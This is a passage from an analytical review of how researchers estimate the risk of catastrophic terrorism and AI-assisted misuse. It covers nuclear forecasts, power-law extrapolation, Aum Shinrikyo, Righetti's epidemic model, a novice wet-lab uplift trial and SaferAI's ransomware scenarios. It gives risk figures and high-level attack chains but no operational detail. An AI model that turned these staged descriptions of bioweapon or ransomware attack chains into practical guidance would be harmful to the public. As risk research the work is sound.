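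The last column of the table uses the rule of three. Setting the probability of no attacks in *T* years to 5% gives λ*T* = 3.0, so after *T* years without an attack, the rate is below about 3/*T* with 95% confidence. This means that any higher rate would produce such a long gap less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being lower, which would also depend on what we believed beforehand. After 20 years without an attack, the limit is 0.15 attacks a year, or about one every seven years. Bunn put the cost of a nuclear attack at $4 trillion, so the expected loss at that rate would be $600 billion a year. His own estimate was a little over $100 billion a year, so 20 years without an attack can't rule it out.

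The rule assumes that the years are alike, so the record should start in 1945 only if the Cold War years were like later ones. No terrorist set off a nuclear weapon during the Cold War either, but Bunn thought there was a good case that no terrorist group had both the interest and the ability before the late 1980s. If so, the lack of attacks in those earlier years reflects a lack of attackers, and it can't show how likely a capable group would be to succeed.

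People often read too much or too little into a period without attacks. In December 2009, Arms Control Wonk (2009) remarked that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the survey's five-year estimates to prove valid. But a forecast of 16% is compatible with no attack. Booker and colleagues made a similar mistake. They calculated that the average five-year forecasts implied roughly a 50% chance of no attack of a given kind in 15 years, and concluded that the forecasts were no better than flipping a coin. The 50% is the probability the forecasts gave to what happened, not a measure of their accuracy. The study also concludes that nearly all the experts should have answered below 10%. But by its own table, a 15% chance of an attack in each five-year period implies a 52% chance of four consecutive periods without one.

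They did illustrate a better approach, which is to treat the survey as a starting belief and update it on new data with Bayes' theorem. The decade without an attack then lowered the average ten-year probability of a nuclear attack from 29.2% to 23.2%. They cautioned that the survey was too weak to provide a good starting point, but the small change still shows how much any estimate made after such a decade would depend on people's initial opinions.

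None of this shows whether the forecasters were calibrated, meaning, for example, that events they rated at 30% happened about 30% of the time. Checking that requires dozens of events with similar ratings. Weather forecasters get that many in a season, but the specialists who answered Lugar's survey faced four overlapping questions whose answers probably depended on the same few groups. A 2025 survey about AI and epidemics has the same problem because its most important question is about an event that nobody expects to happen often enough to measure its frequency.

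### Estimating huge attacks from smaller ones

The Defense Department asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, whether anyone could anticipate terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction. JASON's report, *Rare Events* (2009), found no credible method for doing so. JASON wrote that nobody can test a model of events that have never occurred, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". It also rejected the argument that the threat was too urgent for normal scientific standards.

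JASON did see one way to estimate the rate of large attacks. If they come from the same distribution as small ones, researchers can fit a model to the small ones and extend it. Seismologists do this with earthquakes, which become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. Their model gives a long-run rate of big earthquakes that engineers can use in building codes, though it can't predict when the next one will strike. Seismologists can also keep testing the model against new small earthquakes.

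The deaths in terrorist attacks follow a similar pattern, called a power law. In an analysis by Aaron Clauset and colleagues that JASON reviewed, the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people is, for the larger attacks, roughly

$$P(X \ge x) \propto x^{-1.38}$$

Attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are therefore about 24 times rarer. JASON gives a factor of 240, which is right only for attacks of exactly a given size. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because extreme cases are far more common than on a bell curve. In an ideal power law with this exponent, the largest 1% of attacks would cause about 28% of the deaths.

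The data covered 28,445 attacks from 1968 to 2006, of which 9,101 killed someone. The September 11 attack on New York killed 2,749 people, while the next largest in JASON's account, the school siege in Beslan, Russia, killed about 400. Even so, JASON used the fitted curve to calculate a 23% chance of at least one attack as large as the one on New York during the period, and estimated a chance of about 7% for the following decade.

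Clauset and Woodard later studied the question more carefully in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012). They combined several models of the tail and refitted them to many resampled versions of the data, since a handful of extreme attacks can shift the curve a lot. They estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack the size of September 11 since 1968. A range that wide is realistic, because reducing the exponent in the formula from 1.38 to 1.18 makes an attack of that size about three times as likely when we extrapolate from attacks with at least ten deaths.

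No attack that large occurred in the decade after JASON's report, as one would expect if the chance was 7%. Two later attacks fell in the gap between the death tolls of Beslan and New York, which makes the gap look less like a natural break. Islamic State killed more than 1,000 captured recruits near Tikrit, Iraq, in June 2014, and the attack led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel in October 2023. The database that JASON used would have split the second into many attacks, because it counted each target separately. The forecasts of the 2000s concentrated on exotic weapons, but the killers in the largest massacres of the next two decades mostly used guns.

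JASON also listed reasons to distrust the extrapolation. The 7% figure is based on a constant number of attacks per year. The smooth curve combines separate distributions for bombs, guns and knives, and it leaves out any kind of attack that has never happened. A terrorist nuclear attack or an engineered epidemic could kill far more people than the curve predicts. If AI made a new kind of attack possible, a model fitted to the old kinds would not account for it until the first one succeeded.

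### The record of people who tried

One way to follow JASON's advice to study smaller and more common events is to look at attempts, which are much more frequent than successful attacks. The Violent Non-State Actor CBRN database records cases in which people outside governments pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It contains 581 attempts to obtain a weapon, of which 263, or 45%, succeeded. Individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in 10 of 48 attempts, or 21%.

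Success here means acquiring a weapon, and many of the weapons in such cases are poisons that could harm only a few people. The 45% therefore covers an early part of the attack chain, and using it as the chance of causing mass casualties would greatly overestimate the danger. The 21% is also imprecise because it is based on only 48 cases, so the true share could easily be anywhere between 12% and 34%.

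A larger problem is that failed attempts can go unrecorded. The researchers depend on news reports, court records and other public sources, which cover a person who obtains a poison and gets caught but miss somebody who orders equipment, gets nowhere and gives up after two months. If only one in three failed attempts by individuals became public, the 38 known failures would represent 114 actual ones, and the success rate would fall from 21% to 8%.

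Other gaps bias the rate in the opposite direction. Some people may have obtained an agent and then hidden or discarded it. Governments also keep some cases secret, and those might include the most capable attackers. Undercover operations add people who would never have found a supplier without the FBI's help, and whether they count as successes or failures depends on the coding. Like the terrorism convictions that RMS used, the database is more useful for seeing which kinds of people try than for estimating how many do.

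Unreported failures make the intent rate look too low and the success rate too high, because each one is another person who tried. If two-thirds of failures are missing, 124 individuals sought biological agents instead of 48, while the number who succeeded is still ten. As with RMS's count of plots, the two errors cancel when a modeler multiplies attempts by the chance of success and takes both numbers from the same records, but not when the attempts come from a survey and the success rate from the database.

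### Aum Shinrikyo

The most informative case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that expected the end of the world and decided to help bring it about. By the early 1990s it had thousands of members, assets of hundreds of millions of dollars and its own laboratories, and its recruits included trained scientists. Bunn lists it with al-Qaeda as a group that tried to buy nuclear material on the black market. Few attackers before or since have had so much of the skill, resources and intent that modelers look for.

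Its biological program failed. Between 1990 and 1995, members released what they believed to be deadly agents several times in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. In 1993, people living near one of the group's buildings complained about a foul smell, and scientists later showed that the group had been spraying harmless bacteria from the roof.

Aum had more success with chemical weapons. It released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The Tokyo attack killed 13 people and injured thousands. That was far fewer deaths than the group intended, and fewer than a single well-placed bomb has often caused.

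This supports Mueller's side of the argument, because a group that seemed formidable failed at steps that outsiders might have considered easy. But the same leaders and the same poor scientific judgment affected every attempt, so the failures were related and together provide little more evidence than a single failure would. Even ten fully independent failures would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of success per attempt was below about 26%.

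It's less clear how far the lesson extends to other attackers. Aum's leader valued loyalty over competence and wanted results quickly, and members had little freedom to report that something wasn't working. A group with the same budget and better management might have succeeded. Some of Aum's mistakes were gaps in knowledge that an expert adviser, human or AI, could have pointed out, but getting the leader to accept the advice would have been harder.

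The anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory who had worked with anthrax for years. He died before he could be tried, and some scientists still doubt that the evidence was conclusive. If the FBI was right, one experienced specialist with access to a suitable laboratory killed people with anthrax, which Aum Shinrikyo had failed to do despite its wealth and large staff. Classifying attackers by money or headcount would have put Aum in the most dangerous class and failed to identify Ivins as a serious threat.

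## A model of lone attackers who start an epidemic

Righetti's 2025 model, published through the research institute GovAI, sorts attackers by education, and Ivins would belong to its most dangerous class. The model covers individuals and groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organization. It estimates how often they would start an epidemic, which Righetti defines as more than 10,000 deaths within three years, and how much AI could add to that rate. The model excludes governments, large groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so it covers only part of the danger from biological attacks.

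The idea of a chain of steps goes back to a simple version that Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson published in 2020. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) lists the steps in order as a harmful intention, an idea, biological data, a live organism, testing and release. Sandberg and Nelson asked whether the many weak actors or the few powerful ones were more dangerous. They found that a powerful actor would probably be behind any successful attack, but that weak actors could quickly overtake the powerful ones if the chain became shorter.

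Suppose there are 1,000 novices for every expert, and that an expert passes each step 90% of the time and a novice 50%. An expert is then 1.8 times as likely to pass any one step, and about 6,700 times as likely to pass 15 in a row. This more than offsets the novices' greater numbers, so experts account for nearly nine in ten successes. If technology removes seven of the steps, an expert is only about 110 times as likely to succeed, and novices account for nine in ten successes.

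Righetti's version has six factors:

$$H = \sum_c A_c \times L_c \times O_c \times R_c \times E \times D$$

For each class *c*, *A* is the number of people with the education and money to try, *L* is their chance of success in the laboratory, *O* is their chance of overcoming the obstacles outside it, and *R* is the intent rate. *E* is the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and *D* is the number of deaths if it does. *L*, *O* and *E* together make up the chance of success in the population equation.

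### Who could make a virus

The number of people is the most certain of the six factors. American universities award about 2,600 relevant doctorates in laboratory biology a year. Righetti multiplies this by 16 years, by the 60% of graduates who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world, which gives a little under 90,000. He uses 16 years rather than a full working life because earlier classes were smaller and learned older techniques. After comparing the result with private estimates, he settles on 150,000, with a 90% credible interval of 40,000 to 400,000. Similar calculations give 20 million science and engineering graduates and 200 million other people.

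Laboratory success is the chance that someone with a working laboratory, and no police to worry about, could make a known virus. It depends on how long the person keeps trying. Righetti looked at how long past attackers had spent on their plots and at what forecasters expected, and used diets and gym memberships as a rough check. The share of people still trying roughly halves whenever the time doubles:

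$$S(t) \approx \frac{1}{t}$$

Here *t* is measured in months and starts at one. About a third of those who work for a month would last three months, and one in 12 would last a year. Combining these shares with the median answers from a survey of forecasters gives the success rate for graduates.

| Time before giving up | Share of graduates who start | Chance of success | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
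| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28% |
| 12 months or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56% |

The total is about 1%, and more than half of it comes from the few who would keep going for a year. If AI helped only these people but guaranteed their success, the total would rise to just over 8%. A larger increase would require AI to help people who now give up sooner, or persuade them to continue.

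Righetti chose a success rate of 20% for PhDs and 0.05% for people without a science degree. For PhDs, the survey had implied about 11%, while an earlier panel of 12 experts had estimated 55% to 75% for highly skilled people. The specialists Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought even a PhD would struggle outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could learn the work online.

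Operational success covers the steps that a laboratory trial leaves out, such as getting materials, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. Righetti compared it with other difficult crimes. Two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured their target (6%), but 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded (78%). The success rate in the CBRN database was about 20%. These rates are too far apart to narrow the estimate much. Righetti then raised the figure for novices, because anyone who had managed the laboratory work would be unusually capable. His tables use 65% for PhDs and 26% for everyone else, although he writes that he raised the novices' figure to 50%.

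### Who would try

The intent rate is the hardest factor to estimate. Researchers can test skill in a laboratory, but no ethical experiment can count the people who want to cause an epidemic, and the indirect evidence varies widely. Righetti's central estimates are 0.3 serious attempts a year per million PhDs, 0.03 per million graduates and 0.01 per million others.

Past biological plots suggest a low rate of attempts. Righetti counts 13 people in the CBRN database who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and judges that about two cases in 30 years might have involved an epidemic weapon if one had been available. That gives about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. He gets 0.1 by assuming that such attempts are as common as known plots to kill American presidents, which he puts at 32 in 400 million person-years. This second estimate depends heavily on who counts as a potential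 attacker. The whole US population has lived through well over 10 billion person-years since 1945, and using that total would lower the rate to about 0.002.

Some survey respondents gave answers as high as 100 per million, which would mean 15 serious attempts a year by PhDs alone. Righetti suspected that they had misread the question, and gave the survey little weight here.

Secrecy also means that public records can miss many would-be attackers. For one poison, they show about eight incidents in the United States this century, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people intending to use it was above ten *a year*. The number of people who intend to attack also changes over time. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, so a long-run average can be a poor guide to the next decade.

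Arguments about motive don't settle the number either. Most terrorists want attention or political change, and an epidemic would kill their own supporters. But people who act alone have fewer supporters to protect, and a few ideologies welcome mass death.

We can check the intent rates by multiplying each one by the number of people in its class, including those who would fail. This gives 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide, or about 80 in three decades, far more than the 13 on record. Either most attempts go unnoticed or the rates are too high. About two of the 2.6 would come from people without a science degree, who almost never succeed, while people with PhDs would together make only one attempt every 22 years. Most of the attempts a government counted would therefore come from people who pose little danger.

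### The baseline

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People who could succeed | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Intent rate per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Yearly chance of an attempt by one of them | 0.59% | 0.16% | 0.03% |
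| Share of the risk | 76% | 20% | 3% |

Across the three classes, there is a 0.77% chance each year that somebody who could succeed will try. Righetti puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 20%, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15%. PhDs make up fewer than one in 1,000 of the people in the model but account for about three-quarters of the risk, much as Sandberg and Nelson's chain would suggest.

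Righetti's summary tables label the operational row as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the calculation uses the same numbers as the share who succeed. Taking the label literally would give nearly the same total, 0.16%, but PhDs would account for only 36% of the risk. Using 50% for the novices, as the text suggests, would raise the total to 0.19%. Both changes to the total are small compared with Righetti's 90% credible interval of 0.02% to 1.4%.

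Righetti gets the 20% by multiplying a 40% chance that a known virus could spread widely enough, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it then takes off, and rounding up the result of 16%. He withholds some of the evidence because it is sensitive, so readers can't check this factor as well as they can the others. Survey respondents mostly thought it either very likely or very unlikely that a suitable virus is known, so an average of their answers doesn't represent either group's view.

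### What AI changes

In Righetti's main scenario, AI passes two tests. In a randomized trial, the share of graduates who can make a virus within three months is ten percentage points higher with AI than without it. A panel of judges also rates the attack plans that graduates write with AI as satisfactory. He then changes several factors, with the following cumulative effects.

| Change, added to those above it | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
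|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.15% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.58% |
| Others' laboratory success rises from 0.05% to 1% | 0.68% |
| Intent rate doubles among graduates and others | 1.13% |

The PhDs' share of the risk falls to 21%. Only the first change corresponds to something the trial would measure, and it accounts for about a third of the increase. The planning test doesn't affect the calculation, because Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning would be roughly offset by the people who got through the laboratory stage being less exceptional.

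Even the first change requires extrapolating from the trial to real attackers. A trial can pay people to stay for three months, but by Righetti's curve only a third of real attackers would last that long. The trial therefore overstates how long most attackers would persist. But attackers who continued beyond three months would presumably do better than the trial's participants, so the two errors partly offset each other.

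The doubled intent rate accounts for nearly half of the increase. Righetti's reasoning is that people who know AI has improved their chances will be more willing to try. He gives no evidence for a factor of two in particular, but the baseline contains a hint about how strongly intent might respond. PhDs are 50 times as likely as graduates to succeed once laboratory and operational success are combined, and ten times as likely to try. If intent rises as a power of the chance of success, then

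$$\frac{i_1}{i_0} = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 50} \approx 0.59$$

An elevenfold increase in graduates' chance of success would then raise their intent rate about fourfold, and a twentyfold increase for the others would raise theirs nearly sixfold. The yearly chance of an epidemic would be 2.2%, twice Righetti's figure. This is probably too high, since PhDs may also think of such attacks more readily for reasons unrelated to their chances of success. Intent might also hardly change, because would-be attackers would have to hear about the improvement and believe it, and bombs would still be easier.

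Capability and intent multiply each other, so studying them one at a time can badly understate the danger. In Righetti's simulations, deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 a year if only their intent rate rises to one per million. If both rise, deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

### Why 2,000 deaths a year is too low

Righetti assumes an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average, a figure he bases on natural epidemics. Multiplying that by the yearly chance of an epidemic gives about 3,800 deaths a year in the baseline, but he reports 2,000.

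The lower figure is a median. Righetti gives every factor a range, and a computer draws 100,000 combinations and calculates the deaths for each. Half of the combinations give more than about 2,000. Suppose we had only three equally plausible estimates: 100, 2,000 and 40,000 deaths a year. The median would be 2,000, but the expected harm is the average, which would be about 14,000. The median would stay at 2,000 even if the highest estimate were 40 million.

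Righetti's 90% credible interval runs from 146 to 35,000 deaths a year. If the simulated results follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies), then

$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2} \approx 2{,}000 \times 4 = 8{,}000$$

where σ, the spread on that scale, is about 1.67. The 3,800 falls in between because it mixes the two kinds of number. The 2.5 million is close to the mean of Righetti's range for deaths, whose median would be about one million, while most of his other central values are closer to medians.

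The same correction raises the AI scenario from 14,000 deaths a year to nearly 60,000. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, compared with the 12,000 Righetti reports. At his value of $8.75 million per life, the added harm would exceed $400 billion a year, compared with his $100 billion. The mean depends heavily on the extreme cases we know least about, which is a good reason to publish the median beside it, but anyone comparing this danger with others by expected harm needs the mean.

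### What other forecasters made of it

Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed a draft in the spring of 2025 and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic was 0.1% a year in the baseline and 0.6% with AI. The experts thought AI would raise the number of capable people to 350,000, about a third of Righetti's 981,000. Some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same factor did not overlap. All 11 had read his reasoning and numbers before answering, which probably pulled their medians toward his.

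The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a larger group of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who answered without seeing Righetti's estimates. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Righetti used this survey for several of his factors, so it isn't independent confirmation of his result.

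The experts also thought safeguards would work well. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a dangerous virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against users who try to get around the safeguards, and the law required companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen customers and orders.

Most respondents expected AI to need until after 2030 to match the virologists, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. The experts had forecast that the risk would be 1.5% if this happened. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey in which the median was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different respondents, so their results aren't directly comparable. One explanation for the gap is that people imagine a model that passes a hard test would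 also be dangerous in many other ways, then find the real one less alarming.

### A trial with 153 novices

When Righetti wrote his report, he knew of no public study that had measured how well non-experts do in a biology laboratory. He then helped run one, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that model the making of a virus. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

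Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better. So the models of mid-2025 very probably did not raise the completion rate on these tasks by the ten points that Righetti's scenario requires.

The trial is much weaker evidence about smaller gains, because so few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues added an analysis after seeing the data, in which they pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI raised success on the core tasks by about a third, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 times. Applying that estimate to graduates in Righetti's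 model would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 0.16%, or to 0.20% at the top of the interval.

Participants also had an easier job than an attacker would. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials or hide, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. But 156 hours is less time than a determined attacker would spend.

A larger gap is that the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant experience. In Righetti's baseline, doubling the PhDs' laboratory success adds as much risk as making graduates nearly five times as successful. As in the bell-curve example, a trial of novices would miss any increase in the PhDs' success.

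AI helps novices far more with tasks on a computer, but much of that advantage evidently did not carry over to the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found a fourfold gain in novices' accuracy on biosecurity tasks, and novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. In a post for the AI evaluator METR (2026), Righetti noted that o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

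Forecasters had not expected this. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people, who predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the yearly chance of a large human-caused outbreak only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

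They also said that if 25% of an AI group succeeded and only 5% of an internet group did, their median estimate would be 0.7%. That gain of 20 percentage points is twice Righetti's trigger, but it would only about double their estimate of the risk, while his scenario multiplies the risk by seven. Part of the difference arises because their question covered laboratory accidents and attacks by anyone, which helping novices would do little to change.

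### Is hands-on skill the barrier?

Biologists use the term tacit knowledge for skills that are hard to write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If novices fail because they lack such skills, even perfect written advice from a chatbot would help them little. Peppin and colleagues took roughly this position in 2024. The controlled studies they reviewed had found no statistically significant gain in planning an attack, and they argued that attackers still need specialist training and laboratory access after getting information. The trial gives this view some support. Only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks, and both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single AI model.

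Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity organization SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They think beginners can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, and that the simplest route to misuse needs only those techniques, though diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They point to the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and to high-school students who compete in genetic engineering. Unlike the trial's participants, however, most of those students had teachers.

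In the trial, 55% of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive and growing, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. But very few participants managed the later tasks.

SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks to find out why (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). One task began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right approach in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the bench was therefore 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count, so poor hands-on skill explained fewer of the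 failures than it had seemed to.

Wrong advice from the models was therefore a large part of the problem, at least for this task. The 41% may overstate how easy the bench work was, because people who caught the models' errors were probably more careful in general. Still, a better model can eliminate such errors, though not a person's lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these errors.

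This makes the trial a weak guide to current models. After seeing its results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 7% of an AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those rates would still be well short of Righetti's trigger unless the internet group did much worse than before. But forecasters have been wrong in both directions here. They expected AI to succeed on the virology test at least five years later than it did, and they predicted about five times as many laboratory successes with AI as the trial found.

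## Models of AI-assisted cybercrime

Anyone modeling biological attacks has a few dozen plots to learn from. Cybercriminals attack every day, and most of them want money, so their choices depend partly on costs and prices that outsiders can observe. Their victims also report some of the losses. The FBI's complaint center recorded more than $2.77 billion in 2024 from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or manager to redirect a payment, according to *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025). The same paper puts that year's ransomware payments at $813.55 million. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

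A model of cybercrime can therefore be proved wrong within a year or two of publication. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason to publish numbers, because if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly losses stay flat, its makers can look for the mistake.

Records of cybercrime losses are incomplete because many victims don't report them, and a few incidents cost far more than the rest. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes a dataset of more than 12,000 incidents with an average cost of $6 million and a median of $170,000. If the costs follow a lognormal distribution, about nine in ten incidents cost less than the average.

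Estimates of worldwide cybercrime losses differ widely. In 2026 Kamilė Lukošiūtė, John Halstead and Luca Righetti put them at about $500 billion a year, a baseline that Anterola and colleagues divide among five tiers of attacker to set a danger threshold. *A Bonus-Malus Framework for Cyber Risk Insurance and Optimal Cybersecurity Provisioning* (2021) cites a forecast by the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures of $10.5 trillion a year by 2025. That would be about 9% of world output, which is hard to believe. But even the $500 billion is mostly inferred, since the two recorded totals for 2024 add up to less than 1% of it. Trends are easier to test than totals, because a source that misses half the losses every year will still show a doubling.

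### Two ways to grade an attacker

The research organization RAND grades hacking operations by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) adds rough estimates of how many actors can reach each level but no higher.

| Level | Comparable to | Time | Budget | Actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security training | Days | $1,000 | About 1 million |
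| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Weeks | $10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | 100 to 1,000 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state support | A year | $10 million | 10 to 50 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | About 5 |

The levels describe operations, so a country capable of OC5 can also run a crude phishing campaign. The counts come from a survey of about 20 people and treat each country as one actor.

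In FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method companies use to express security risks in dollars, an analyst rates an attacker's ability as a percentile of the whole attacker population and rates the defense on the same scale. If a company's defenses stop everyone below the 90th percentile, one in ten randomly chosen attackers will get through. Analysts usually enter a range for each rating, so an attack's chance of success is the chance that the attacker's rating exceeds the defense's.

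Percentiles are awkward for measuring the effect of AI. If AI improved everyone's skill equally, every attacker would keep the same percentile, and only the rating of the defense would fall. In the earlier bell-curve example, a task that needs skill three standard deviations above average sits at the 99.87th percentile. With AI it drops to the 99.38th, which looks tiny even though more than four times as many people can now do the task. RAND's levels have a different problem. They count people and dollars, so an amateur whose AI does the work of ten professionals is still OC1 by headcount, despite achieving OC3 results.

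### SaferAI's nine scenarios

The most detailed models of AI-assisted cybercrime come from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that published a general method and its application to hacking in December 2025. Modelers using this method choose scenarios, split each one into factors, and estimate the harm without AI. They then pick indicators of AI ability, such as test scores, and ask experts how each factor would change as the indicators rise. Finally, they combine the answers in a simulation.

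The four factors match the terms of the population equation, except that the number of actors includes only those who already carry out that kind of attack, so it combines the number of people with their intent. SaferAI doesn't need a separate intent rate because it can count active criminals.

| Attacker | Attack | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Invoice fraud by email | Small and medium companies, regional banks |
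| OC2 | Data theft and extortion | Clinics, law firms and similar organizations |
| OC2 | Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | Small and medium companies |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Banks, retailers, telecom companies |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Small and medium companies |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large companies |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Regional power company |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Large power company in several states |
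| OC5 | Espionage | Weapons and aerospace contractor |

Murray and colleagues chose common, realistic attacks and left out those where they expected AI to make little difference. We therefore can't use the share of the nine scenarios in which AI helps to estimate the share of cybercrime it helps with.

### A ransomware gang in numbers

In the scenario with the fullest public documentation, groups of about ten criminals attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. These groups are called "affiliates" because they rent ransomware from a developer. They practice double extortion, in which they lock the victim's files and also threaten to publish stolen ones.

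The attack chain has nine uncertain steps, from getting into the network (60%) to locking the files (80%). The hardest is running malicious software without being stopped, at 50%. Each probability assumes that the previous step worked, and multiplying all nine gives a 6.4% chance of success. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since only about 30% of victims pay. The baseline without AI is then

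$$10 \text{ groups} \times 200 \text{ attempts} \times 0.064 \times \$0.8 \text{ million} \approx \$102 \text{ million a year}$$

This is about one five-thousandth of the $500 billion worldwide total.

To get ten groups, Murray and colleagues started with roughly 700 affiliates and assumed that 200 were groups of the right size. They estimated that 40% of those groups attack companies of the size in the scenario, 40% of these use double extortion, and 29% of these get in by the method in the scenario. The 40% for double extortion comes from one source, while others they listed found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Some of those cases may not have involved locked files, but a figure of 90% would give 21 groups and double the harm. Murray and colleagues also argued that skilled groups are especially likely to use double extortion, yet they applied an average share for all attackers.

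The number of attempts is even less certain, because criminals rarely publicize their failures. One estimate, based on staff time, was 150 a year. Another worked backward from successes. Affiliates of the LockBit ransomware service had about three victims each per year, and other records suggested up to six. Murray and colleagues treated this as roughly three or four successes *per person*, or 30 to 40 for a group of ten, but elsewhere their model treats an affiliate as a whole group. They chose 200 attempts, which produces about 13 successes per group. That is two to four times too many if the records count groups, and less than half the correct number if they count people.

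Recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the damage, come from surveys by the security company Sophos. In the 2025 survey, companies with 100 to 250 employees reported costs of $638,000. In the 2024 survey, companies with revenue of $10 million to $50 million reported $1.5 million. Using the 2024 figure would double the scenario's total.

A comparison with worldwide ransom payments supports the estimate. Murray and colleagues scaled up the gangs' ransom income to about 3,000 affiliates and got $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that victims paid in 2024. The comparison assumes that every affiliate earns about the same, and it doesn't cover recovery costs.

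### From test scores to uplift

To estimate uplift, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to suppose that an AI could complete every task up to a certain point in the ranking. The experts then estimated each factor for an attacker with full access to that AI.

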